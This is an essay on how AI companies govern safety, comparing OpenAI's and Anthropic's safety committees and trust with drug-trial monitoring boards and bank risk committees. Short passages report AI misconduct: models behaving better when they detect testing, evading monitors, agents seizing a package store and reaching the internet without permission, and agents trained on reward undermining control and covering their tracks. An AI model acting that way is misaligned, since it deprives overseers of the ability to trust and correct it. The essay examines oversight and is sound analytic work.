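A sponsor that continued a trial after a written warning of harm would also face lawsuits from injured patients. Doctors and hospital ethics committees could refuse to enrol anyone else, and the FDA, which must approve the drug before the company can sell it, would ask about the warning. The record of compliance also partly reflects common interests, because many recommendations are easy to accept. For example, a company gains little from finishing a trial of a drug that doesn't work.

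AI safety committees lack most of the support that trial panels have. Executives see the test results before the SSC does. No US regulator has to approve a model before its release, and a developer can ignore a warning and sell the model the next day without the public ever hearing about the warning. Formal consent therefore matters more for an AI safety committee than for a trial panel. The SSC's two formal requests seem to have succeeded without such outside support, but neither is known to have met resistance.

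An AI committee could still have information that executives lack, if there was a good reason to keep it from them. Tests lose their value when a model has already seen them or when staff can train it to pass them. After Astra scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, OpenAI worried that the result was contaminated and built a private set of 20 recent vulnerabilities. An outside group could hold a similar set, run it before launch and report to the committee first. Staff would eventually need to know what had gone wrong so they could fix it, so the set would have to be replaced regularly.

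### Capability thresholds as stopping limits

A capability threshold only partly resembles a trial's stopping limit. Both are supposed to settle, before anyone sees the results, what happens when a number gets too high. But a stopping limit is based on comparing deaths in two randomly chosen groups, while a capability threshold usually depends on experts judging, without a control group, whether a model could do something dangerous. Crossing a capability threshold generally leads to more safeguards rather than a stop, as with Astra. The company can also change its thresholds between models, whereas a sponsor that moved a limit mid-trial would have to explain the change to the FDA.

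AI developers also test repeatedly, and each retest gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If staff adjust it slightly after each failure and test it again, for up to five attempts in total, its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, assuming independent attempts. Lowering the chance of a lucky pass to 1% on each attempt brings the total chance back to about 5%. A committee could ask how many times a model took a test before it passed, and require a stricter pass mark for each retest.

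Stopping limits would suit misbehaviour better than capability, because staff can count instances of misbehaviour. But if a model does nothing wrong in n tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, the rate could be 1%, and a company that wanted to rule out a rate above one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 clean tests. Unlike a drug in a trial, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Counts from ordinary internal use would be harder to distort, though they depend on monitors that a model like Astra can sometimes evade.

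The O'Brien–Fleming limits make it hard to stop a trial early, because stopping for a benefit that isn't real misleads later patients. Limits for harm in AI tests would need to make stopping early easy, because a company that pauses a test for a false alarm loses only a few days. The limit for the most serious events could be a single case. For example, if an agent got onto the internet without permission, staff would stop that kind of test at once and could not resume it until the committee consented.

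Requiring the committee's consent to restart work would be less burdensome than requiring it for every test, because the work has already stopped and the committee needs to meet only after something has gone wrong. The rule would also have applied at a useful time in 2026, when OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, soon after its agents had taken over the package store. The attack on Hugging Face followed within the week. The committee might also have agreed to the restart, but somebody would first have had to explain to it how the agents had gained control of the store.

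## Expertise, time and staff

Before a committee lets staff restart a dangerous test, its members have to judge whether the staff's explanation of what went wrong is sound. They need enough knowledge to notice what an assessment leaves out and enough time to read it closely. Part-time members can't check every detail themselves, so they also need staff who answer to them rather than to the executives.

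### Noticing what is missing

A director who has never tried to break a model could reasonably take Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on disguised hacking requests as good news, without asking how many attempts an attacker gets, as someone with that experience would. If each rewording has an 8.5% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twenty will get at least one answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards may catch the attacker. The director should next ask how well those safeguards work, but wouldn't think to do so from the refusal rate alone.

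In 2023 Kolter and several colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that a program could generate strings of characters that made chatbots answer forbidden requests. Strings developed on freely available models often worked on commercial ones too. Of the other members OpenAI named in 2024, Nakasone had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Seligman had been Sony's general counsel. The four members have experience with attacks on models, hacking, business and law. None of them is a biologist, although OpenAI's safety framework covers biological weapons.

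A small committee can't have expertise in every danger, so its members have to be able to call in experts. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, it said it would retain outside experts to support the work, including Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity official who was already advising the company on security. Joyce was well qualified, but a committee that wants a second opinion on OpenAI's security should be able to choose someone who doesn't already advise the company.

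### How many hours members have

Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors have found that American directors spend roughly 250 hours a year on each board, or about six working weeks. An SSC member's hours also have to cover the rest of the Foundation's business, including its grants. If half of them go to safety, a member has about 125 hours a year for it. OpenAI released more than ten models in the twenty months before Kolter testified in May 2026, or at least six a year. If all the safety hours went to releases, a member would have about 20 for each, and none for incidents, training plans or changes to the safety framework. Minor releases need less time than a model like Astra. For comparison, METR and Redwood's two long reports from the summer of 2026 total 152 pages, which would take five hours to read at two minutes a page, without checking anything.

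OpenAI wrote in November that its new safety requirements slow releases. Fewer launches would give committee members more time for each one, but OpenAI's new structured safety documentation also gives them more to read.

Members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee probably have even less time to spare. Narasimhan runs Novartis, and according to Anthropic he also sits on the board of the American drug industry's trade association and helps govern the University of Chicago and Harvard Medical School. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of his appointment, Liddell is a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an energy company, and of the Council on Foreign Relations, and chairs New Zealand's largest environmental foundation. Busy people can be good directors, but a chief executive will find it hard to clear a week when a problem arises with a model.

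Bank governance offers a benchmark for time commitments. After the 2008 financial crisis, the British government asked David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to review how banks were governed. The Walker Review (2009) recommended that outside directors of the largest banks commit 30 to 36 days a year, and that the chairman give the bank at least two-thirds of his working time. The directors' figure is close to the American average, so the chairman's would make the real difference to an AI company's committee. A chair who worked on safety three days a week could follow a model from training to launch, read incident reports as they came in, and tell the other members which questions deserved their limited hours. Few professors or chief executives could do this without giving up their main job.

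*High-performing boards* (Bhagat and Kehoe, 2014) reports a McKinsey survey in which directors who thought their board had a very high impact said they spent about 40 days a year on its work, twice as many as those who thought their board had little impact. The survey is weak evidence that spending more time increases influence, because directors who work hard may simply like to believe that their work matters.

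### Staff who answer to the committee

Four full-time specialists working 1,800 hours a year each would give a committee 7,200 hours, compared with 625 from five members spending 125 hours each. Staff can also do work that members can't fit between meetings, such as rerunning a test or reading a month of security alerts.

The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets this out. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly for grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated when questioned in Musk v. Altman that the nonprofit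 had no staff dedicated to AI safety research, and called it a "grantmaking organization".

Taylor had a point, because a safety committee doesn't need a research laboratory, though it does need people who can read research. By late November there was still no public sign of dedicated staff, but the committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't announced. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, again questioned whether the committee had enough support, but it relied on a warning that Not For Private Gain had issued in November 2025, so it adds little new evidence. The clearest change since September is that Christiano has joined as another part-time member.

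Money isn't the obstacle to hiring specialists. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. Ten specialists at $1 million each, a generous guess at the cost of hiring them away from AI companies, would take 1% of that.

If OpenAI lends the committee employees, it matters who hires them, reviews their work and decides on their next job. An employee on loan for a year will probably hesitate to write a report that embarrasses the manager she is going back to. OpenAI can also reorganise the teams the committee depends on. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved over about two years, including the preparedness team, although the company disputes having dissolved that one. A committee that had relied on any of those teams to explain test results would have had to find someone else.

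Under rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a US-listed company can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay whatever the committee considers appropriate. A safety committee with the same right could hire two or three specialists of its own and still borrow OpenAI's employees for everything else. The evaluators described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* might also share what they learn with the committee, but the company, not the committee, engaged them.

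### What Christiano adds

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought the committee an expert on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he helped lay the foundations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to produce answers people rate highly. A closely related method trains agents to get as much reward as they can. In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that this could lead them to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggest the danger isn't just theoretical.

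That background is directly relevant to Astra, which behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests but was harder to monitor. Christiano would probably ask whether training had taught the model to behave better or to reveal less, and what evidence would distinguish the two, where a layman may see one good result and one bad one. He joined too late to ask this before Astra's release, but he can ask it about the next model.

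The appointment also met a deadline in the agreements, which gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who didn't sit on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the year was up. *OpenAI Report Card* says the timing looks like a public relations move during an uproar over safety. That may be partly true, but a company that wanted only good publicity would have been safer appointing someone less likely to disagree with it in public. Christiano published his estimate of the risk of losing control of AI on the day he joined.

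Christiano's promise to recuse himself applies to his government work, so he can take part in any committee decision. At the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, he had worked on evaluating frontier models, including capabilities that matter for national security. The promise puts the committee at a disadvantage because he will no longer help to produce the government's latest results, which would be among the best independent checks on what OpenAI tells the SSC. Without it, however, he would have been testing OpenAI's competitors for the government while helping to govern OpenAI, which would have been worse.

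One expert also has limited time, and this one has a second job. The other members may now leave the hardest technical questions to him. If they do, the committee's judgement on those questions will be his alone, and it will be wrong whenever he is.

### Regulated industry or technical knowledge

Anthropic chose a different kind of member. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most regulated industries. The argument for a member like him is that he has spent years working under the kind of rules that AI companies have barely begun to write. He knows what a company gives up by holding back a product until the evidence is good enough, and he is used to outsiders checking that evidence. He is also not used to the AI industry's ways of thinking, so he may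 question practices that its employees no longer notice, such as companies testing their own products.

His experience includes a failure to report a problem to a regulator promptly. In August 2019, when he was already chief executive of Novartis, the FDA announced that a Novartis subsidiary had known of manipulated animal data before the agency approved its gene therapy Zolgensma in May, but had not told the agency until late June. The FDA still considered the treatment safe enough to stay on the market. Novartis said it had wanted to finish its own investigation before reporting. It then promised to tell the agency of any credible allegation about its data within five business days. An AI company's safety committee could use the same rule, and few AI researchers would have learned from experience why it is needed.

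A drug company's chief executive has experience seeking approval for medicines, but not deciding whether to grant it. The FDA makes that decision with its own doctors and statisticians. No American regulator does the same for AI models, so an AI company's safety committee may be the last body able to block a release, and a chief executive who joins one would have to do the FDA's part of the work without its staff.

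Liddell, a former finance chief of three large companies, knows how controls fail and how to question auditors. He could also work out what a three-month delay would cost, which would make it harder for executives to exaggerate the figure. But he isn't trained to judge whether a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. When Narasimhan joined, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the only AI researcher among Anthropic's seven directors, so an outside director who wanted a colleague's technical opinion would have had to ask the man whose decision she was reviewing.

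The strongest argument for choosing directors with technical knowledge is that they can't easily get it from someone else in the middle of a conversation. A director who doesn't understand an answer can't tell that it is evasive. Knowledge of regulated industries is easier to get from outside, because much of it consists of procedures that a consultant can write down. On a two-person committee, it therefore seems better for at least one member to be able to read the test results without help. A committee with its own technical staff could manage without such a member.

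### What large banks must have

Since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has required bank holding companies above a certain size, now $50 billion in assets, to have a board risk committee.

| Required at large banks | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's safety and risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| An independent chair who hasn't worked for the bank in the past three years | Kolter has no job at OpenAI | Both members are outsiders |
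| At least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm | Kolter and Christiano have studied AI risk, but neither has run risk management at a large company | Both have held top jobs at large companies, but neither in AI |
| A chief risk officer who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive | No known equivalent | A Responsible Scaling Officer, who informs the board; no known direct line to the committee |
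| Meetings at least quarterly, with full records | Not public | Not public |

The AI companies most clearly lack the rule about the chief risk officer. That rule gives the committee a full-time senior employee who is supposed to bring it bad news and whom it can question without going through the chief executive.

Silicon Valley Bank had such a committee and still collapsed in March 2023. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the board hadn't received adequate information about risks from management and hadn't held management accountable for them. The bank had broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the measured risk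 even though the bank still held the same bonds.

A committee member who had managed such a model might have asked what had changed apart from the assumption. The chief risk officer was the natural person to warn the committee, but the bank was effectively without one from about April 2022 until January 2023. During those months, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from below 0.5% to above 4%. By the bank's own count, the committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, but the extra meetings don't seem to have made up for the missing officer.

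Even with the rule in force, the post could stay vacant for most of a year. Federal Reserve staff told the bank in 2022 that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all deficient, but the bank failed before it fixed them. A safety committee could protect itself a little better by making some decisions, such as starting a training run above a certain size, depend on the post being filled.

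### Two studies of bank expertise

Silicon Valley Bank is only one case, and a vivid failure can mislead. Two studies of many banks give broader evidence, though their findings seem at first to conflict.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States from 1995 to 2010. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management every year. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five highest-paid executives and earned close to what the chief executive did. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking or finance experience. Banks with higher scores had a lower risk of extreme losses the following year, and those with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans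 and better returns during it.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) measured the share of each bank's independent directors who had financial expertise, for example from a career in banking, investment or accounting. Banks with a larger share of experts took more risk in the years before 2008. They did slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if expertise on the board made banks safer.

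The studies measure different things. A chief risk officer's job is to find dangers, and the study of risk controls gave banks a higher score for having a powerful one. An independent director represents shareholders, who collect the profits if a risky strategy works, while deposit insurance and the government bear part of the losses if it fails. A director who understands mortgage securities well enough to see that they are profitable may therefore encourage the bank to buy more. The study of risk controls also gave banks credit for having a finance expert on the risk committee, but its score mostly measured the risk officer's standing, so it can't show what such a director would achieve alone.

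The earlier thresholds were 1% for a committee acting for the public and about 9% for a company that bears only a tenth of the loss. They show how expertise can lead to either result. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and a member who can't judge it guesses 12% to be careful.

| Member | Estimated risk | Refuses above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layman who weighs the company's interests | 12% | 9% | Refuses |
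| Expert who weighs the company's interests | 5% | 9% | Approves |
| Expert who weighs the public's interests | 5% | 1% | Refuses |

Replacing the layman with the first expert makes the estimate more accurate but the outcome worse for the public. The layman was right only by luck, since he might have been just as nervous about a model with a 0.1% risk, which both experts would approve.

Experts can also share the same mistaken beliefs. Many of the finance experts on bank boards had learned to value mortgage securities from the same models and during the same long rise in house prices. AI researchers also tend to share beliefs about what tests can show, often because they have worked at the same few companies. A committee of former AI company staff might miss an error that the whole field is making.

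Neither study proves cause and effect. Banks that planned to take more risk may have recruited directors who understood it, and cautious banks may have been more likely to give their risk officers power. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods that reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. The two patterns are still a reasonable guide for AI companies, because in both industries taking a risk can bring large private gains while the losses fall mostly on other people.

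An AI company's board should not get credit for safety merely because it includes AI experts. A founder of another AI company might understand Astra's test results perfectly and see them mainly as a reason to launch. A more useful test is whether candidates have ever argued against releasing something or published evidence that a popular method was unsafe. Kolter's work on breaking chatbots and Christiano's warnings about reinforcement learning are good signs. SSC members also serve a nonprofit whose duty is to its mission, which should push them towards the public's threshold. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance the public interest against the stockholders' interests.

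But without its own staff, the SSC resembles the expert boards in the second study more than the banks that scored well in the first. Those banks had a senior officer whose full-time job was to look for problems. The committee could become more like those banks by choosing such an officer itself, setting the officer's pay and requiring a report from them before every vote. The officer could disagree openly with the chief executive only if the committee alone had the power to dismiss them.

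## Appointment, pay, removal and resignation

A risk officer whom the chief executive can dismiss has a reason to keep quiet, and so does a committee member whom executives can get replaced. Suppose an outside member thinks a launch carries a 3% risk of serious harm, above her limit of 1%. She can stop it, but with probability r she will then lose her seat to someone who approves everything. She also expects a later launch with a 10% risk, which she would stop if still on the committee. Stopping the first launch avoids 3 percentage points of risk now but adds an expected 10r points later, so it lowers the total only if r is below 0.3. If she has an even chance of losing her seat, she lowers the total by letting through a launch that she considers too dangerous. She may reason the same way at the next launch, because she can always imagine a more dangerous one after it.

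A member whom nobody can remove doesn't have this problem, but she can still lose if the people she overrules can take the company's staff, money or customers elsewhere.

### Who appoints and who pays

Chinese stock market rules require listed companies to publish independent directors' objections, so researchers can study how job security affects dissent. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2016) found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chairman who had appointed them left, and in the last 60 days before they reached the legal limit of six years in the post. Companies that change chairmen may have more to object to, but that doesn't explain the rise in the last 60 days. Some directors had apparently withheld objections until they had little to lose.

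In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) found a similar pattern in American companies. Where a larger share of directors had joined after the chief executive took office, the chief executive earned more and was less likely to lose his job after poor results, even if those directors counted as independent. Success may explain part of this, because a successful chief executive outlasts the directors who hired him.

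Pay can also discourage committee members from objecting. A US Senate inquiry into Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, found that its directors received about $350,000 a year in cash and shares. One member of the audit committee, John Wakeham, also had a consulting contract with the company worth $72,000 a year. This doesn't prove that money kept the directors quiet, but anyone who objected risked losing a good income.

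Paying safety committee members in shares creates a more direct conflict of interest, since a delayed launch may lower the shares' value. A fixed fee avoids that conflict. But a committee chair who works three days a week, as the Walker Review proposed for banks, would have to give up most other work and would depend on the fee. The threat of removal would therefore weigh more heavily on the chair than on a professor who gives the company a few hours a month. A fixed term of several years, with pay guaranteed for the full term even if the company removes the chair, would reduce that pressure at little cost to the company.

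### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's outside directors were formally very secure in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors chose their own successors and had no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. The board had shrunk to six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman (the company's president and chairman of the board). The outside directors were Toner, D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive, so the three outsiders needed one insider, and Sutskever joined them.

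On Friday 17 November, the four dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. They publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

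Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The talks broke down on Sunday night, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. Staff who wanted to leave could now move together and keep working for Altman, at a company with the computers to continue the work.

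On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. His change of side left the three outsiders without their fourth vote. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, many employees also stood to lose money, because they held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value. Some of them had been about to sell shares.

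Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him. In return for the three departures, Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation, which became the WilmerHale review. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. When the review ended in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors.

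### Could the board have won?

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors with the power to override investors can harm investors and defeat the directors' own purpose. Interviewed for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that OpenAI's directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman was still in charge, the directors who cared about safety had gone, and safety-minded researchers had left.

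The paper takes its name from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company Unilever bought in 2000. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee, and several American states sold their Unilever shares in protest. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

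Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the decision. The boycotts can't account for all of that, because Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 over its attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. The reversal is better evidence for Fried's argument than the share price. Unilever couldn't easily remove the independent directors, but it owned the business and could sell the rights they were trying to withhold.

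Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson from their own defeat. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that, in their experience, a company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments should step in.

Others think OpenAI's board could have won if it had acted more competently. It gave employees no example of what Altman had done, although the directors had a 52-page memo of complaints. It had no successor who was ready to stay, and it gave its largest investor no time to prepare. It also relied on a four-vote majority that would have ended if one director changed sides. Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that the process had been rushed and that the board was inexperienced. Prediction markets often put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50% during those days, so people following closely didn't consider the board's defeat inevitable.

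On *The TED AI Show*, Toner said the directors told almost nobody in advance because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had suspected. That is a good reason for keeping the plan secret until Friday, but a poor one for the board saying so little on Saturday, when he already knew. She also said people inside the company heard only two options, Altman's immediate return with a new board or OpenAI's destruction. The board could have challenged that story by describing its evidence, although it may have had legal reasons for caution.

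The employees' threat may also have been partly a bluff, since Business Insider later reported that many of them hadn't wanted to work for Microsoft. But the board couldn't safely test it. If most of the staff had left, the directors would have kept control of a company with few researchers, while the research continued at Microsoft, where they had no say. For people worried about how Altman handled safety, that would have been worse than taking him back.

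Fried's examples show that a legal right is worth little if the other side can leave and take what the right governs, but they don't show that every use of such a right fails. Staff have to accept far more when a popular chief executive is dismissed than when one model is delayed by two months, and most employees would probably not give up their shares over a delay. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 without a revolt, though executives made that decision because of staff concerns. An outside committee that ordered the same delay, gave its reasons and had the support of some researchers would be in a much better position than OpenAI's directors were in 2023.

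### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI Group, the company that sells the models, so it still formally controls the business. But Gioino notes that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Fried told her that Altman had chosen the current directors, which slightly overstates what the record shows. Messages disclosed in Musk v. Altman show Altman discussing possible directors with Nadella before his return, but D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, took part in the negotiations and kept his own seat. All the other directors except Altman have joined since, so by Coles and colleagues' measure the board is almost entirely co-opted.

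If the Safety and Security Committee asked the Foundation to back a delay, most of the people hearing the request might already have approved the launch date as directors of the company. To agree, they would have to decide they had been wrong and explain this to the executives they work with.

The agreements with the attorneys general required that a second Foundation director, in addition to Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Such a director hasn't voted for the company's plans and has no duty to its stockholders, so she can judge a launch solely by the Foundation's mission. Two such directors can also support each other, which makes it easier to dissent.

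Christiano's seat meets that requirement. But two independent directors can't outvote a majority who sit on both boards, and that majority could presumably remove them, as a majority removed Altman from the board in 2023. The shared directors therefore keep control. Requiring a majority of Foundation-only directors would have done much more to separate the two boards.

Two of the shared directors also run companies that buy from OpenAI. Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, which builds customer service agents partly on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app gives subscribers access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. Both companies benefit from getting better models sooner, and both have reason to stay on good terms with a major supplier.

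The effect of these ties shouldn't be exaggerated, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 even though Poe already depended on OpenAI's models. The usual remedy is recusal from decisions that affect a director's own company. That works for a single contract, but a director whose company uses most of OpenAI's models would have to stay out of decisions on most releases. Taylor left the committee in 2024. If D'Angelo is still a member, it would be simpler to give his place to someone whose company isn't a customer.

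### How Anthropic's trust holds its power

Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust because they thought being a public benefit corporation wasn't enough. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that status doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them an incentive to serve it.

The October 2026 share filing divides votes among five kinds of shares.

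| Share | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Class F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Class A | The public, the founders and other investors | The other 49.9% |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
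| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven control it. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share follows the public's vote if the founders can't reach a majority. The Class F share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust should gain power over several decades as the founders leave.

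After the founders' share lapses, the directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Longer terms would give an outside director more time before she needs support for another term.

For now, executives are more involved in appointments than the trust's independence suggests. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq does not require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the one it has. Nominating committees normally also recommend which directors join other committees, so she may have a say in who joins the safety and risk committee.

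*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes an arrangement that they helped draft as the company's lawyers. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the serving trustees have since elected new ones for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. A trustee who opposes a launch therefore needs her fellow trustees' support to keep her seat. She doesn't need the executives' support, although they can advise against her.

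Trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic, so they don't lose money if a delay lowers the share price. A fee for their time would put less pressure on them than a stake would, as long as executives couldn't cut it during a dispute.

Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left the following April for a US government post, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The other trustees are now Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat is empty. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the serving trustees had little time to learn about the company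 before it went public.

### Who can overrule the trust

The weakest point in the original design was that stockholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe against the trustees. Such changes required a supermajority of stockholders, and the required share was to grow over time. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of the company's charter, the general threshold rose to 85% in November 2024, alongside a separate test for the founders' voting stock. Critics argued in 2024 that nobody had shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

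Fried considers the failsafe, which he calls a kill switch, the best part of the arrangement. He expects trustees to back down when investors strongly object, because they don't want to lose their positions. But if that fear restrains trustees from reckless acts, it also restrains them from stopping a profitable model that investors want to sell, which makes the trust weak on safety.

The rules changed again before the company went public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on LessWrong in early October, loops (2026) found that the September charter gave other stockholders no way to override the trust without the trustees' agreement. The post concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing later that month that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. The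 employees' Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters, are probably part of that mechanism.

If Mowshowitz is right, the new arrangement is better protected against outside investors, since a hostile fund couldn't abolish the trust by buying shares. But the people who can overrule the trustees are now mainly those who build and sell the models. Anthropic's founders and staff could do so by voting, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive and staff had to threaten to leave to defeat the board.

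### A dispute over a risky release

After Altman's dismissal, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't, according to Time. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a repeat was possible. Her view seems more realistic, because the trust can act through the directors it elects.

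Suppose the executives want to release a model next week that the trustees would think is too dangerous. The trustees can object only if they know about the release. The charter gives them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but an ordinary release isn't a transfer. They can ask for information, but the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets. With a week until launch, a few days of argument over documents may be enough to decide whether the model is released.

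The trustees would then turn to the directors. In early October the board had seven seats.

| Who elected them | Directors |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, and one vacancy |
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi |

The seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors on each side. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If each director had voted with those who elected them, the launch would have gone ahead. The trust had a majority only once it filled the seat, which it had left empty for more than four months. Trustees who want to be able to stop a launch should always have a replacement ready.

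With the seat filled and all four directors agreed, the board could order the chief executive to wait and dismiss him if he refused. But the trust's directors don't have to vote as the trustees wish. They owe duties to the company as a whole, and Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, may weigh a delay differently from a national security expert. The trustees can replace a director who disagrees with them, but that also takes time.

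If the board held firm, the founders could try to overrule the trust with the employees' support, or they could threaten to leave. All seven had worked at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic, so people would take a threat to leave seriously. Amazon and Google have no votes, but either could offer a departing team jobs and computers, as Microsoft did in 2023.

A united group of founders would therefore probably win a long fight. The trustees have a better chance if they ask only for a delay and the founders disagree among themselves. If three founders opposed the chief executive, he would need the other three to control the Class F share, and if four opposed him, they would control it. Staff opinion could also help the trustees. Many people joined Anthropic because of its views on safety, and they might not sign a letter demanding the release of a model that their colleagues had called dangerous.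 According to NDTV Profit, the company's prospectus also warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so a delay shouldn't surprise stockholders.

OpenAI's safety committee has the advantage of being able to order a delay itself, without going through another company's directors. The executives' easiest response would be to persuade the directors who sit on both boards to end the delay or replace the members who asked for it. They would probably succeed if the dispute stayed confidential. They would find it harder if the committee had put its reasons in writing and the directors expected those reasons to become public.

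### Resigning in protest

A member who is about to lose a dispute over a decision can still resign and say why. Resigning ends any influence she had, so it helps only if the company would rather change its decision than explain her departure.

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

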